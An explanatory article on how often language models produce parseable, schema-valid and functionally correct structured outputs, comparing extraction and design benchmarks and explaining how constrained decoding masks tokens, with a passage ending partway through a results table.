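# How reliably language models produce valid structured outputs and designs

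## Structured outputs and the levels of validity

A structured output is text that a large language model writes in a fixed format so that another program can read it and act on it. The most familiar example is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation for lists and labelled values. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, JSON is one of the formats that applications use most to exchange data. Language models also write computer programs, computer-aided design (CAD) models, circuit layouts and parts lists for machines. In each case, the program that receives the text either accepts it or fails.

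How often the program accepts the output varies widely with the task. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from Wikipedia passages into JSON, and the median model followed the required format on 97.5% of records. Engineering design is harder. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) set 16 open-ended design tasks, mostly chips and components that guide light, for 11 pairings of a model with agent software (the tools and control loop around the model). The number of tasks for which a pairing submitted a valid design ranged from two to all 16, but the pairing that did so for all 16 met the performance targets on only two. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what each benchmark counts as valid.

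### Why a model's output can break its format

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, appends it and feeds the longer text back in. Nothing in this loop checks whether the text so far can still become a valid record. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a curly brace, which an unconstrained model can generally produce at any point, even where it makes the JSON invalid. Training makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. Constrained decoding, which blocks format-breaking tokens as the model writes, is a separate addition to the loop. A length limit can also cut off the output before the closing bracket, or the model may refuse the request and produce no record.

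A person reading a parts list will hardly notice a stray comma, but a program may halt on it or interpret the text differently from what it seems to mean. In the internet standard for JSON, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, Bray (2017) warns that when an object uses the same name twice, many programs keep only the last value while others report an error.

An artefact is the structured object that a model writes, whether a JSON record, a program or a CAD model. A checker is a program, such as a parser, compiler, collision test or simulator, that decides whether an artefact meets a rule. A hard constraint is a rule whose violation makes the artefact unusable, however good the rest of it is. Rules can also express preferences, such as low weight or low cost, which an artefact can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

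### One shelf, four ways to fail

Suppose a customer asks for a bookcase 900 mm tall with two boards, and with room on the lower board for binders 320 mm tall. All the wood is 18 mm thick. A model should produce something like this, where `x_mm` is the left edge of a part and `z_mm` its bottom edge:

```json
{"parts": [
  {"id": "left",  "type": "side",  "length_mm": 900, "x_mm": 0,   "z_mm": 0},
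  {"id": "right", "type": "side",  "length_mm": 900, "x_mm": 618, "z_mm": 0},
  {"id": "lower", "type": "board", "length_mm": 600, "x_mm": 18,  "z_mm": 300},
  {"id": "upper", "type": "board", "length_mm": 600, "x_mm": 18,  "z_mm": 650}
]}
```

Parse validity means that a program can read the artefact in the required format. If the model adds a comma after the last part in a JSON list, a strict parser returns an error, because JSON allows commas only between values. The downstream program then gets no parts, even if every measurement is right. The JSON standard, edited by Bray, lets parsers accept non-JSON extensions, so the same text may pass with one parser and fail with another.

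A record is schema-valid if it has the fields, types and nesting required by its schema, a formal description of the format. On the next attempt the comma is gone, but the upper board's length is written as "600 mm" in quotation marks, which makes it text instead of a number. The `type` keyword in JSON Schema (2020), the usual language for writing schemas, catches this error. The `enum` keyword, which lists the permitted values, would catch a part of type "plank" where the schema allows only "side" and "board".

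Suppose every field has the right type, but the lower board is 620 mm long. It starts at 18 mm and ends at 638 mm, while the right-hand side panel occupies the space from 618 to 636 mm. The board runs through the panel and sticks out by 2 mm on the far side. This violates spatial validity, which requires that parts attach legally and do not overlap. The design still passes the schema, because 620 is a valid number. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, explains that validation is quick because it does not look up data elsewhere in the same record. A schema is therefore the wrong tool for comparing where one part ends with where another begins, which requires a collision test.

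The last failure is functional. The boards are back to 600 mm and everything fits, but the upper board sits at a height of 600 mm instead of 650 mm. The lower board's top surface is at 318 mm, which leaves 282 mm, too little for the binders. A carpenter could build this bookcase and it would stand, but it does not do what the customer asked. Functional success is the level at which the checker has to know the request. For the bookcase, the check takes one subtraction, but for a catapult it requires simulating the throw.

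Other fields use their own rules in place of the shelf's collision test. Momeni and colleagues run design-rule checks, which test whether a factory can make the layout, on all 16 design tasks. They also check connectivity and operating limits, and a circuit-level task can involve around 50 checks before performance is measured. The boundaries between levels also differ between studies. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, had models design machines for the building game Besiege as JSON lists of blocks, each attached to an earlier block. Their "parse validity" includes the required fields and valid references to parent blocks, much of which a JSON benchmark would count as schema validity. Singh and colleagues combine parsing and schema validation into a single pass rate.

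Passing one level of validity is weak evidence that an output will pass the next. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models as ordering agents, which turn a customer's words into an order record. With a schema enforced, four of the models produced schema-valid records every time, but the share of correct orders was 81.3% for GPT-OSS 120B, 36.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.0% for Gemma-2-2B.

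### The arithmetic of validity

A validity rate is the share of outputs that pass a stated check. Because each level presupposes the one below it, the overall rate is a product of conditional rates, where the vertical bar reads "given that it":

P(works) = P(parses) × P(matches schema | parses) × P(fits together | matches schema) × P(works | fits together)

With invented rates of 98%, 95%, 60% and 50%, the product is 28%, and perfecting the first two levels would raise it only to 30%. This assumes that improving an earlier rate leaves the later ones unchanged, which may not be true. In a test of small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared a prompt that only asks for JSON with an enforced schema that allows only the answer. Schema validity rose from 70.0% with the prompt to 99.0% with the schema. Executable accuracy, roughly the share of outputs that run and give the correct result,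 rose only from 24.5% to 26.8%. If only schema-valid outputs can execute, the success rate among valid outputs fell from 35% to 27%. If it had stayed at 35%, executable accuracy would have risen to about 35%.

If an artefact has n parts, such as bricks or fields, and each is right with probability q independently of the others, the whole is right with probability qⁿ, which falls as n grows. A design of 60 parts, each right 99% of the time, is therefore fully valid about 55% of the time. At 99.9% per part, the figure is 94%.

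Real data follow the formula qⁿ only loosely. On the text records of Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of individual values and 48.6% of whole records exactly right. At that accuracy per value, the formula predicts 46% perfect records if each holds four values (0.825⁴) and 32% if each holds six. The median schema has four properties, but many records hold more than four values because 61% of the schemas contain lists of objects or deeper nesting. Errors probably cluster in the harder records, leaving more of the others entirely correct. When errors cluster, qⁿ underestimates the share of perfect artefacts.

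The remaining formula is about trying again. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.4 and k = 5 this gives 92%. The gain is useful only if a checker can identify a successful try, which is easy when the test is parsing and often hard when it is function. Because more tries raise the chance of success, a validity rate is incomplete without the number of tries. For instance, Zhang and colleagues report Best@N, the best score among N candidates, which cannot fall as N grows.

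This calculation also assumes that tries are independent, but this time the assumption makes the estimate too high rather than too low. Suppose the 40% is an average over two kinds of task, half with a 70% chance of success per try and half with a 10% chance. Five tries then succeed on 99.8% of the easy tasks and 41% of the hard ones, or 70% overall, well short of 92%. In the extreme case, the model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so extra tries add nothing.

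Momeni and colleagues found some evidence that failures concentrate on particular tasks. When they ran Sonnet 5.5 three times on every task, results on some design tasks varied considerably between runs, while other tasks failed all three times. They also gave another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, twice the time and 1.5 times as many test runs on the evaluator. The number of tasks with a valid final design rose from three to six out of 16, but the other ten stayed unsolved. A larger budget differs from independent retries, but this result also suggests that more attempts help little on some tasks. So 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, computed from an average p, is best read as an optimistic estimate.

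### Two traps in reported figures

Some published validity rates exclude outputs that failed an earlier check. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report spatial validity only for the machines that parsed. The figures below come from their throwing task, where the machine must launch a boulder as far as possible, and from a workflow in which one model call plans the machine and others build it. Each model had eight attempts.

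| Model | Parsed | Spatially valid, among those that parsed | Valid, among all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |

By the middle column, o3 ties with DeepSeek-V3 and beats Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over all eight attempts, however, it produced fewer usable machines than either, and the same number as Doubao Seed 1.6, whose spatial rate is less than half of o3's. Eight attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence, but running more would not remove this distortion. The conditional rate is useful for finding where a model fails, but not as a substitute for the overall rate.

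Mean scores taken only over valid outputs are misleading in a similar way. When a single model call wrote the whole throwing machine, Kimi K2's valid machines averaged 6.85 and DeepSeek-V3's averaged 4.67. But only three of Kimi K2's eight machines were valid, compared with six of DeepSeek-V3's eight. If invalid machines score zero, Kimi K2's average falls to 2.6 and DeepSeek-V3's to 3.5, which reverses their ranking.

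Averaging over valid machines only can also make a destructive workflow step look helpful. GPT-5 started the planned workflow with eight valid machines averaging 3.87. After a round of revision without simulator feedback, the average rose to 5.35, but only one valid machine was left. If the seven lost machines are counted as zero, the average fell to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues state under these tables that the means cover valid machines only, so a careful reader can redo the calculation, but not from the means alone.

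Leaving failed outputs out of a score does little harm when there are few of them and the study reports how many. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which scores graphs that models write in a set format, drops unparsed outputs from its later measures and reports the excluded share. For Qwen3-8B that share was 0.2%, about five outputs in 2,417. Where failures are common, scoring them as zero is safer. Momeni and colleagues count invalid designs as zero in their mean score, and also report the share of tasks with a valid submission and the share on which the design reached at least 95% of every performance target. For JSON and tool calls, *The Constraint Tax* recommends reporting schema validity, answer accuracy, executable accuracy and the rate of wrong answers in a valid schema. The last rate measures how often errors pass every parser and validator and so reach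 the next program unnoticed.

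## Validity and accuracy of model-written JSON and other formats

Current models almost always produce valid JSON when the record is short. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, one model graded the answers of ten others and returned each verdict as a record with three fields. Over 486,620 calls, the record was valid in 100.00% of multiple-choice gradings and 99.99% of open-ended ones. Validity rates fall when a schema restricts what each field may contain, and fall much further when it has hundreds of fields. On every benchmark that measures both, models produce valid output more often than correct content.

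### Short records with strict rules

The most recent figures come from *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), which tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on questions about Wikipedia articles and company filings. The models answered each question in three calls, first listing the entities in the question, then collecting facts about them, and finally writing the answer. The schemas had only three or four top-level fields, but they limited the length of texts and the form of identifiers. The prompt included the schema, but nothing forced the models to follow it. When a record failed validation, the model received the error message and could retry up to three times.

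| Model | Valid attempts | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.9% | identifier in the wrong form |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.1% | text too long |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.7% | identifier in the wrong form |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.4% | identifier in the wrong form |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | text too long |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | copy of the schema instead of data |
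| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.6% | code fence around the record |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.9% | code fence around the record |

All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts began with a code fence, the row of three backticks that marks a block of code in Markdown, although the prompt forbade it. A strict JSON parser rejects such text. Removing the fence made 90% of Sonnet 5's fenced records valid but only 45% of Haiku 4.5's. Most of the remaining records contained a text that was too long. Broken JSON syntax was very rare. Apart from the fences and a few introductory sentences before the record, the only parse error among the 1,126 failures was an empty answer.

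Some of the remaining failures depend on the schema as much as on the model. Identifiers had to begin with a lower-case letter, so when a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`, the record failed. Sonnet 4.6 often slightly exceeded a length cap. When Verma checked the same 178 outputs against a schema with higher caps, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. With retries, 948 of the 973 three-call runs finished with valid records throughout. Verma did not check whether the answers in those records were correct.

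### Formats other than JSON

Good results on JSON do not carry over to every format. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 2,035 examples, covering 44 tasks and 18 formats. Some formats are plain data, such as JSON, CSV, XML and TOML (a notation for configuration files). Others are rendered visually, such as HTML pages, SVG drawings and Mermaid diagrams. The models either wrote the output from a description or converted it from another format. The prompt requested the format, but nothing enforced it.

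The scores measure content as well as validity. For data formats, 20% of the score depends on whether the output parses and 80% on the share of expected items, such as field names, that it contains. For visual formats, 70% depends on whether a second model finds the right features in the rendered image. GPT-4o had the highest average at 76.0, followed by GPT-4.1-mini and o1-mini, both at 75.6. Qwen3-4B was the best open model at 67.0, and Phi-3-mini came last at 40.8. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are best treated as historical.

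The University of Waterloo's news release about the study, *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times*, presented the average as an error rate. That does not follow from the scoring. If every output parsed and contained 70% of the expected items, the average for data formats would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, with no invalid output.

Scores varied widely by format. When writing from a description, GPT-4o scored 99.4 on JSON and 100 on CSV, but 90.2 on TOML and 70.3 on XML. The six open models scored between 0 and 16 on TOML, although Qwen3-4B reached 91.0 on JSON. No model reached 50 on Mermaid diagrams. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models lag most on visual output, especially in less common formats. Part of the shortfall again came from how models wrapped their output. The prompt told them to put it between two markers, and in one conversion task Phi-3-mini often misspelled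 the closing marker, which lowered its score.

### Valid records with wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark of Singh and colleagues, released in April 2026, directly measures the gap between valid form and accurate content. It has 5,000 records from Wikipedia, 209 from scanned documents and 115 from recorded meetings. Singh and colleagues gave the models all of these as text to test extraction separately from vision and speech recognition. The prompt included the schema, and each answer could be at most 2,048 tokens. The averages give more weight to records with complex schemas.

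| Source | GPT-5.4: valid records | GPT-5.4: values right | GPT-5.4: records entirely right | Best model on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% | GLM-4.7, 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | 92.0% | 54.6% | 10.1% | Gemma-4-31B, 67.2% |
| Meeting transcripts | 86.9% | 18.0% | under 1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.7% |

A wrong value in a valid record is hard to notice. In one of the meeting records, a model gave the target market as people aged "25 to 35", but the participants had said 15 to 35. The value has the right type and looks plausible, so only a comparison with the transcript would reveal the mistake.

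Strict scoring widens the gap. A value counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", and a list with the right items in the wrong order loses points. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score on text rises from 82.5% to 88.7%, which suggests that differences in wording explain some of its errors but not most. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the text records still contain reference errors. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the same models might do better with it on.

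The benchmark comes from JigsawStack, which sells structured extraction as a service and ranks its own model, Interfaze-Beta, sixth out of 21, a reason for caution about the ranking. The gap between valid and correct records appears for all 21 models and in benchmarks from other groups, so it does not depend on the ranking.

### Prompting, enforcement and choice of model

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) found a similar gap on much simpler material. It used 995 short messages of the kind offices receive by email, such as IT support tickets, sick-leave notes and requests to borrow equipment. GPT-4o generated the messages from finished records of five to about ten fields each, and the researchers checked the messages by hand. They tested 22 open models, from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and GPT-4o for comparison.

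Each model was run in five set-ups, which differed in whether the prompt contained the schema and an example, and in what the software enforced. The percentages below are out of the 21,890 outputs that 22 models produced on 995 messages.

| Schema and example in prompt | Enforced by software | Entirely correct | Failed outright | Wrong values or extra fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | nothing | 7,791 (36%) | 1,597 (7.3%) | 14,171 |
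| yes | any JSON | 6,800 (31%) | 445 (2.0%) | 15,792 |
| yes | the schema | 7,646 (35%) | 18 (0.1%) | 20,652 |
| no | the schema | 6,129 (28%) | 135 (0.6%) | 28,903 |
| no | any JSON | 2,271 (10%) | 726 (3.3%) | 45,951 |

Enforcing the schema on top of the full prompt nearly eliminated outright failures, but the number of entirely correct records fell slightly. Unreadable records became readable but wrong, and some correct records became wrong. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, for instance, went from 433 perfect records to 364. For GPT-4o, the number of records with at least one error rose from 473 to 555. Models that had not seen the schema in their prompt did worse even when the software forced their output into the right shape, as the last two rows of the table show.

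Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that prompting strategy matters more than model size. Their data support this for validity, and for a few models that did badly with one set-up. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 0.01 out of 1 on whole-record correctness when nothing was enforced, but produced 298 perfect records out of 995 with the schema enforced. Size also predicted scores poorly. With the plain prompt, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.40, while the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33.

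However, the choice of model affected the correctness of the content far more than the choice between the two best set-ups. Those two differed by less than one percentage point overall, while the models' scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.52 under the plain prompt. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters shared the top score, but got only about half the records entirely right. Some of the other half will have been usable, because a support ticket has a free-text field for the problem, and a faithful description in different words does not match the reference.

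In two other tests, enforcing the schema also did little to improve content. Singh and colleagues reran three models on the 115 meeting records with the schema enforced. Validity rose by about ten points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Enforcement also made little difference to the strongest model in *When JSON Is Not Enough*. With the schema only in the prompt, its records were still always valid and about 80% of its orders were right. Some weaker models wrongly accepted orders in schema-valid records at double-digit rates.

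### Large schemas

Office emails need ten fields or fewer, while a company's financial report can need hundreds. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents of five kinds, each with a schema to fill in. Contextual AI, an AI vendor, published the benchmark in February 2026. Human annotators spent 67.9 hours extracting the 12,867 reference values, 56 of them on seven quarterly and annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The models, all released in 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 3.

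In the main test, the schema appeared only in the prompt. The table pools results from the six models, and "fields right" counts every field of an invalid record as wrong.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Nesting depth | Length of a correct record (tokens) | Valid records | Fields right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | 883 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
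| Résumés | 31 | 4 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| SEC reports | 369 | 4 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

Overall, 107 of 210 records were valid (51%), and the models got 4.6% of fields right. That share is so low mainly because the SEC reports account for 84% of all fields and the models scored zero on them. Without those reports, the share is 28.0%. Within valid records the models got 72.9% of fields right, but those were mostly the easier documents. The scoring counts each list as a single field, so in the sports results a discrepancy in a nested list of athletes can fail the whole list even when most of its values are right.

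All 20 invalid records for credit agreements came from the two Claude models, whose interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages, so these failures had little to do with extraction. The other four models produced a valid record for every agreement.

On the SEC reports, 20 of the 42 attempts failed because of a trailing comma, and 19 because the model returned nothing. A lenient parser would accept the trailing commas, so the 0% partly reflects the strictness of the parser. It is unknown how many of those 20 records would then match the schema, but probably not all, since about half of Verma's fenced records also broke another rule.

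The structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use constrained decoding, which should make trailing commas impossible. Ferguson and colleagues therefore repeated all 210 extractions in those modes. The share of valid records fell from 51% to 37% (77 of 210). Validity for the SEC reports stayed at zero, and the best model's share of correct fields dropped from 6.9% to 5.5%.

Most of the fall in valid records came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected because their structured modes support only part of JSON Schema and limit its complexity. The rejections eliminated 26 valid records, compared with a net loss of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 15 valid records to five, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 12 to five. For both models, all five were sports results.

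Where the provider accepted the schema, enforcement sometimes greatly improved accuracy. On research papers, GPT-5.2 went from 6.2% of fields right to 51.0%, and GPT-5 from none to 32.3%. But on credit agreements, GPT-5 fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the format may draw the model's attention away from the document. The drop is weak evidence for this, because it amounts to only 22 of 130 fields, about as many as two failed records would lose. The rerun mainly shows that enforcement could not yet handle the largest schemas, and it is much weaker evidence about how enforcement affects accuracy.

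### Why validity falls as records grow

Length alone explains part of the pattern. The formula qⁿ applies to tokens as it does to bricks or fields. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking the format, a 50-token record is valid 99.5% of the time, an 883-token record 92% of the time and a 24,418-token record only 9% of the time. A model can therefore be almost perfect on a three-field verdict but unreliable on a long report, even if its error rate per token is the same.

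The ExtractBench results fit this formula in one comparison but not in another. The 90% validity on sports results implies that about three tokens in 100,000 break the format. At that rate, 46% of research-paper records should be valid, and 39% were. The SEC records are about as long, so 47% of them should be valid, but none were.

The difference is probably due to the variety of fields. A research-paper record is long because it lists 100 or more citations, each with the same few fields, so the model can follow the pattern of the previous entry. An SEC record contains hundreds of different fields, and the model must place each one correctly with little repetition to copy. Résumés and sports results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their records are almost equally long, but the résumé schema has 31 fields and 62% validity, while the sports schema has 12 fields and 90% validity. The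 comparison covers only five schemas and pools six models, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of fields from other differences between the documents.

The evidence on nesting is mixed. The sports schema is the most deeply nested in ExtractBench, at six levels, yet it has the highest validity. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that depth is a weak predictor of valid form and probably matters more for whether the values are right. However, DeepJSONEval, a 2025 benchmark of nested records, reported that performance dropped markedly with deeper nesting. Repetition may explain the difference. A table of age groups and athletes is deep but regular, whereas a deep record with different fields in every branch gives the model no pattern to follow.

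Ferguson and colleagues list splitting large schemas into smaller ones as a direction for research. By the formula above, splitting alone would not help, because the total number of tokens stays the same and every part must still be valid. The gain would come from retries, because if one part of ten fails, the model has to rewrite only that part. Shorter schemas would also be less likely to exceed a provider's limits. The parts would still need to be checked against the document, since a record assembled from ten valid parts can contain as many wrong values as one written in a single pass.

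## Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents errors such as trailing commas and code fences by restricting which tokens the software around the model can pick. A grammar engine first compiles the schema into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text piece by piece and moves between states such as "expecting a field name" and "inside a number". At each step the engine looks up which tokens the current state allows, and the software picks one of those.

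### Masking one token at a time

The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As Dong, Ruan and colleagues explain in *XGrammar* (2024), the engine sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before this conversion. Their probability becomes zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to one. If h is the text so far, including the prompt, and p(t | h) is the model's own probability for token t, the new probability is

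q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h) if t is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Here α(h) is the sum of p(t | h) over all allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call this sum the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. The mask changes almost nothing when the feasible mass is close to one, but removes almost all of the model's next-token probability when it is close to zero.

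Suppose a schema requires one field, `length_mm`, which must be a whole number, and the correct value is 600. The probabilities below are invented, and each piece of text counts as one token for simplicity.

| Text so far | Model's own probabilities | Allowed next | α | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | code fence 0.70, `{` 0.20, `The` 0.10 | `{` | 0.20 | `{` 1.00 |
| `{` | `"length_mm"` 0.90, `"length"` 0.10 | `"length_mm"` | 0.90 | `"length_mm"` 1.00 |
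| `{"length_mm"` | `:` 1.00 | `:` | 1.00 | `:` 1.00 |
| `{"length_mm":` | `"` 0.50, `600` 0.40, `620` 0.10 | digits | 0.50 | `600` 0.80, `620` 0.20 |
| `{"length_mm":600` | `}` 0.95, `mm` 0.05 | `}` or more digits | 0.95 | `}` 1.00 |

Without the mask, the model writes the correct record about 7% of the time (0.20 × 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.95). With the mask, it does so 80% of the time. The mask blocks the code fence, the wrong field name and the quotation mark that would have turned the number into text. It does not block 620, which is also a whole number, so the odds of 600 against 620 remain four to one.

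### When a finite-state machine is enough

Checking every token at every step is slow because a vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the open-source library Outlines, describes a way to do most of this work before generation. The method converts a regular expression, a compact pattern for text, into a finite-state machine and stores a list of the tokens allowed in each state. Generation then needs only a lookup at each step.

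Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the machine rules out only "A". If the model picks ".2", only "42" and "1" are still allowed, because the number already has a decimal point. An allowed token must also leave a way to finish the output. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if the machine can still reach an accepting state from it, and a token valid if it leads to a live state.

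A finite-state machine is enough for dates, identifiers and decimal numbers. It also works for records whose schema fixes the depth of nesting, because the engine can write out each level in advance. It fails when a format allows unlimited nesting, such as lists within lists or brackets in program code, because a machine with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets.

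Such formats need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to one another and to themselves, and a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the states. The automaton puts an entry on the stack when it enters a nested rule and removes it on leaving. The stack can grow without limit, so no engine can store a list of allowed tokens for every possible stack. Dong and colleagues found that the top entry alone determines whether most tokens are valid. A token such as `]}`, which closes two levels at once, is an exception because its validity also depends on what lies beneath. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a JSON grammar, 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens (fewer than 1%) were exceptions, and further analysis of the grammar cut them to 120. The engine checks these during generation and looks up the rest.

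Agents, which call other programs as they work, need the constraint to change midway through an answer. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that lets the model write free text until it produces a tag, such as the name of a weather function. The engine then enforces the schema for that function's arguments and returns to free text when they are complete. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, include this engine.

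Li and colleagues report almost no slowdown, but other measurements vary greatly with the set-up. In one batched test by Reddy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B took 0.15 minutes to work through 500 maths problems without a mask and 1.57 minutes with one. By contrast, the Guidance engine roughly halved the time per token in a 2025 comparison, because when the schema determines the next text, it inserts that text without running the model.

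### Masking and the model's own valid answers

Masking guarantees the format, but it does not produce valid answers in the same proportions as the model would without a mask. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the format allows both. Without a mask, the output ends up valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking doesn't change the probabilities of the first token, so 90% of outputs begin with A, although only about 9% of the model's valid unmasked outputs do. Later masks force the outputs that begin with A into continuations that the model would almost never produce.

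The alternative is to let the model write freely many times, discard the invalid texts and keep the rest. Valid texts that begin with A make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all texts, and those that begin with B make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Among valid texts, the share that begins with A is 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule:

P(t | h, valid) = p(t | h) × s(h + t) / s(h)

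Here s is the survival probability, the chance that the model finishes with a valid text if it continues without a mask. Masking replaces s with a yes-or-no test of whether any valid completion exists.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a format that accepts either 00000 or any five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model that picks each digit by a fair coin toss should produce each valid string with probability 1/17. Under a mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because after a first 0 only more zeros are allowed. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with words. A model is about to describe something as a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar allows neither word. Among the unlikely tokens that remain, "real" is narrowly the most likely, and the only valid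 continuation is "real disaster".

Discarding invalid texts avoids the distortion, but in the A/B example it takes about ten tries to get one valid text, and strict formats can need far more. Özgü and colleagues instead estimate the survival probability with a small model that takes the parser's state and the candidate token as input. They train it on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, each labelled by whether it parsed. On grammars for bit-vector expressions and database queries, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the ideal one than masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long. A closer distribution may not mean more accurate outputs, however, because the model may be right to prefer A, and the valid texts after B may all be wrong.

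Tuccio and colleagues measured task quality. They trained Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to prefer outputs that were likely and contained enough information to reconstruct the input. On three tasks, including translation into written sign-language notation, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the same models with a mask alone.

### Schemas that engines cannot enforce

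Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the engine supports every rule in the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, and tested six frameworks and an unconstrained model. The table gives the share of schemas for which the output was valid.

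| Framework | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

The open-source frameworks all ran Llama-3.2-1B, whereas OpenAI and Gemini ran their own models, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. OpenAI and Gemini scored low because they rejected most schemas. OpenAI accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but every output for them was valid. XGrammar accepted 69% and produced valid output for 28%. Outlines mostly exceeded Geng and colleagues' time limits of 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate output.

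An engine can also accept a schema and silently ignore part of it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules, XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, and XGrammar in three. A failed compilation causes a visible error, but an ignored rule leaves the user with a false guarantee, so it is still worth validating the finished record.

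These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. But support was still uneven a year later, as the rejected résumé schema in ExtractBench showed.

### What happens to the content

Masks reliably enforce simple schemas. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without a mask, 79% to 100% of their records matched the schema. With a mask from Outlines or XGrammar, all did. Content accuracy, the share of values or function calls that were right, also rose for every model that had room to improve.

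| Model | Schema-valid without mask | Content accuracy without mask | Content accuracy with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13 of 14 | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 of 14 | 0.771 | 0.986 |
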